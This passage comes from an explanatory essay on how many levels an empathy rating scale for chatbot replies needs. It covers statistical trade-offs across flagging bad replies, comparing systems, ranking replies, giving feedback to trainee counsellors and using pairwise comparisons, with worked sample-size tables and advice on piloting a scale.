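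The guide *Common Misteaks* advises anyone who needs a cut-off to consider these three measures, which statisticians call sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Specificity is the share of good replies left alone, so it falls from 98 to 60 per cent down the table. With a pass-or-fail scale, the raters in effect pick one row for the service, and the service can't switch rows later if it hires more supervisors.

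Three or four levels therefore suit flagging best, with the extra levels near the bottom of the scale. EPITOME has three levels, but a reply that only gives advice and a reply that insults the person both get 0, and a service would want to separate them. Two levels are enough once the service has chosen a cut-off and written it into the definitions.

### Comparing two systems on average

A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot is more empathic than the old one can tolerate many errors in individual scores, as long as they affect both systems equally. The main risk is missing a real difference because the sample is too small. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of replies needed from each system is:

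n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / (r d)² ≈ 15.7 / (r² d²)

Here *d* is the difference between the systems' averages, in standard deviations of the unrounded score, and *r* is the correlation between rounded and unrounded scores, calculated earlier for well-placed cuts. Rounding shrinks a small difference from *d* to *rd*, so the scale keeps a fraction *r*² of the information.

| | Unrounded | Five levels | Three levels | Two levels |
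|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information kept | 100% | 92% | 81% | 64% |
| Replies per system, d = 0.3 | 170 | 190 | 220 | 270 |
| Replies per system, d = 0.2 | 390 | 430 | 480 | 620 |
| Replies per system, d = 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,710 | 1,940 | 2,470 |

The number of replies needed rises by a factor of about 1.1 with five levels, 1.2 with three and 1.6 with two. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, trace this calculation to work by Cox in 1957. Gelman and Park, in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, similarly conclude that when a variable is used to predict something else, three categories recover about half the efficiency lost with two.

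Three levels are a reasonable minimum for comparing averages, and five are slightly better if raters can use them equally well. But rating fifty extra replies with an automated judge costs almost nothing, so a developer might prefer three well-defined levels.

Rounding increases the number of prompts needed by a larger factor when both systems answer the same prompts, which is otherwise the better design. Some prompts are easier to answer warmly, and comparing the two replies to each prompt removes that source of variation. If the unrounded scores for the two replies correlate at 0.60, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 160 prompts. But rounding also weakens this correlation, so the developer needs about 190 prompts with five levels, 240 with three and 360 with two, the last being 2.3 times as many as with unrounded scores.

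Medical researchers appear to underestimate how much precision they lose by using only two levels. Erik, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell examined 21,435 clinical trials, of which 66 per cent had a two-category outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than trials with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Erik and colleagues conclude that researchers enlarge their samples to compensate, but not by enough. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because some outcomes, such as death, have only two categories.

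Two groups with the same average can also have different shares of low scores. In an example from the comments on Erik's post, one group varies twice as much as the other, and 40 per cent of it falls below the cut-off, compared with 31 per cent of the less varied group. Similarly, a chatbot that is sometimes wonderful and sometimes awful could have the same average as a steady one, so developers should also report the share of bad replies.

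### When nearly every reply passes

Those sample sizes assume well-placed cuts. For a two-level score, the share of information kept at any cut is:

share kept = φ(c)² / (p (1 − p))

Here *p* is the share of replies that pass, and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cut. If 90 per cent pass, the cut is 1.28 standard deviations below the average, where the curve's height is 0.1755. The share kept is 0.0308 / 0.09, or 34 per cent, so the developer needs nearly three times as many replies as with an unrounded score.

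| Replies that pass | Information kept | Replies per system, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 620 |
| 80% | 49% | 800 |
| 90% | 34% | 1,150 |
| 95% | 22% | 1,750 |
| 99% | 7% | 5,470 |

Pass rates this high are realistic for current chatbots. In *The Biased Oracle*, about 85 per cent of GPT-4o's scores for cognitive empathy were at the top level. That set of scores would keep about 43 per cent.

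For comparing averages, where a scale divides the replies can matter more than how many levels it has. Suppose 90 per cent of replies get the top score. Even if the designer divided the remaining 10 per cent into infinitely many levels, the scale would keep at most 36 per cent of the information, because nine replies in ten would still get the same score. A pass-or-fail scale with its cut in the middle keeps 64 per cent. If the designer instead makes one extra cut that splits the 90 per cent in half, the share rises from 34 to 76 per cent.

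When many replies get the top score, a designer can tell them apart by requiring more for that score, such as identifying a feeling that the person has only implied. Harder prompts would also spread the scores out. But a service that flags bad replies may want a threshold that 90 per cent of replies pass, so a scale that is ideal for one of these purposes can be poor for the other.

### Ranking individual replies

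Choosing the best ten of 100 replies for a training manual requires ranking individual replies, which is hard when many of them tie. Even if raters use all the levels equally often, two randomly chosen replies tie half the time with two levels, a third of the time with three and a fifth of the time with five. With three levels, about 33 of the 100 replies would share the top score, and the scores would give no reason to choose any ten of them over the rest.

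Ranking therefore needs several raters and at least five levels, or seven or more if raters can use them. If two raters' impressions correlate at 0.60, one rater's unrounded scores would put about 78 per cent of random pairs in the right order. Averaging four raters' scores would raise that to 88 per cent and break many of the ties.

Ties also complicate checks on whether an automated judge ranks replies the way people do. Agresti (1976), in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, divided normally distributed data into categories in various ways and compared several rank statistics. Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties, usually came closest to its value for the ungrouped data. Tau-b is a sensible choice when the judge and the people use scales of different lengths.

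### Giving a trainee feedback

A trainee counsellor learns very little from hearing that a reply scored 3 out of 5. Feedback does harm when it points the trainee towards the wrong change, and adding a level to an overall scale doesn't prevent that. Separate ratings of a few aspects of empathy, with two or three levels each, are more useful if the definition of each level indicates what to do next.

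Suppose the trainee answers the post about an anxiety attack with "I understand how you feel." On EPITOME's scales, the reply gets 1 for interpretations and 0 for explorations. The trainee can see that the next steps are to name the feeling and ask a specific question. A supervisor who disagrees with the 1 can point to the words in dispute, which is harder with an overall rating of 3.

When ratings are used to measure a trainee's progress, one-level changes are often noise. If scores on a five-level scale have a standard deviation of one level and a reliability of 0.56, the difference between two raters' scores for the same reply has a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. A rise from a 3 to a 4 between two sessions is then weak evidence that the trainee has improved. A supervisor would do better to average the ratings of many replies, preferably with the same raters each time.

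### Comparing replies directly

Raters can avoid levels altogether by reading two replies to the same message and choosing the more empathic one. They don't have to decide where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and a strict rater's strictness affects both replies equally. To turn many such choices into scores, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here *a* and *b* are the estimated strengths of replies A and B. Two replies of equal strength each win half the time, and a reply whose strength is 1 higher wins 73 per cent of the time. The estimates form a continuous scale even though each rater only chooses between two replies at a time.

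Raters can still disagree when they compare replies. In *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024), three patients with prostate cancer compared a doctor's reply with ChatGPT's for 70 questions. They agreed slightly less often than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa of −0.15). An automated judge also had to pick a winner every time, and one version's choices had a correlation of only 0.23 with the patients' majority choice.

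Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, suspected that the forced choice was partly responsible and added a third answer, "equally empathetic". They report that two automated judges had alignments of 0.57 and 0.55 with three patients, which they contrast with the earlier 0.23.

This is weak evidence that the third answer helped. Luo and colleagues don't define their alignment score, the 0.23 comes from a different study with a different judge, and they didn't run the new judges with only two answers. When the new judges compared a doctor's reply with one that Gemini had written or edited, as the patients did, they preferred Gemini's version in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs and used the third answer, no winner, in only 1 to 7 per cent. If alignment is the share of matching answers, a score of 0.57 could mean little more than that the patients usually preferred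 Gemini's version too.

Letting raters declare a tie seems sensible, but it also brings back the problem of neighbouring levels, since raters must decide how similar two replies have to be to count as equal. When the judges compared Llama's own replies with doctors' replies that Llama had edited, 46 per cent of Qwen3's verdicts were ties, while Llama had none. Luo and colleagues examined Qwen3's ties and found that the replies really were similar.

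*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides much stronger evidence in favor of comparisons, though it concerns legal work, not empathy. For each of 30 tasks, such as drafting an email about a merger, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers. Fifty-one lawyers judged the answers. For any given task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with a checklist written by experts or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed.

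| | Comparisons | Checklist scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Neighbouring quality levels in the right order | 88% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

The checklists were only slightly better than chance at separating neighbouring levels. But these results pool about 17 lawyers per task, so they don't show that one lawyer can reliably separate two similar answers. The checklists awarded points for specific content, using 2 to 26 criteria per task, and a five-level scale might have done better. Asking Claude for "intermediate" work may also have changed the style more than the legal substance, in which case the similar checklist scores were correct. The researchers acknowledge that lawyers may have responded to these stylistic cues, and that checklists might do better on answers with mixed strengths and weaknesses.

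Comparisons look most promising for rating empathy when a developer only wants to know which of two systems is better. In the earlier example, with a difference of 0.2 and scores that correlate at 0.60, about 250 comparisons would be enough, while separate ratings would require 380 on a five-level scale or 480 on a three-level one. Each comparison involves two replies, so the raters would still read 500 replies.

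Comparisons take a long time when there are many replies to rank. One hundred replies form 4,950 possible pairs. Comparing each reply with only ten others would take 500 judgements, five times as many as rating each reply once. At the lawyers' median speeds, 500 comparisons would take 16 hours and 100 ratings about 8. The replies would also need to answer the same message, since it is hard to say whether a reply about panic is more empathic than a reply about a divorce.

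The other drawback is that a winning reply may still be bad. "Everyone's mother gets sick eventually" could beat an outright insult, and the result alone would not show that both replies needed flagging. Including a few reference replies that raters have already judged acceptable or unacceptable would help. A trainee also can't learn from the result why one reply won, which is one reason *JudgmentBench* still recommends rubrics for diagnosis.

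### How to choose a scale

A designer can find out how many levels raters can use by piloting a scale with more levels than the task seems to need. If three levels look sufficient, the pilot might use five, each with a written definition and an example. At least two raters should independently score every reply in a sample of 100 or so, chosen to include poor, ordinary and excellent ones. A second sample, drawn at random from the replies the scale will be used on, shows how often each level will occur.

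The designer then looks at the full table of both raters' scores. Several patterns are worth checking, and they call for different changes:

| Pattern in the pilot | What to do |
|---|---|
| Most replies get the same level | Split that level, unless the scale is only for flagging |
| Raters hardly ever use a level | Merge it with a neighbour, unless it marks something rare and serious, such as an insult |
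| Replies that one rater gives neighbouring levels get the same average score from the other | Redefine the levels by something visible in the text, or merge them |
| One rater usually scores a level higher than the other | Keep the levels and train the raters with shared examples |

With enough ratings, Rasch analysis can help distinguish the last two patterns. Redefining levels is usually worth trying before merging them, particularly at a boundary that the decision depends on. For instance, if the service flags everything below a 3, merging 2 with 3 would remove the distinction it needs.

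Raters should then use the revised scale on new replies. Raters in the pilot may have confused two levels only by chance, and if levels were merged to improve agreement on the pilot replies, agreement on those replies will overstate the new scale's reliability.

A scale should be tested for its intended use. For flagging, the designer counts missed replies and false alarms. For comparing systems, the designer checks whether the scale detects a difference between two versions that are known to differ, and how many replies that takes. For ranking, the designer checks how often new raters put pairs in the same order, and for feedback, whether two supervisors would tell the trainee to change the same thing.

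This test needs a larger sample than many designers might expect. If two raters agree on 70 of 100 new replies, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 79 per cent. A rise to 75 per cent with a revised scale would therefore be too small to show that it is better.
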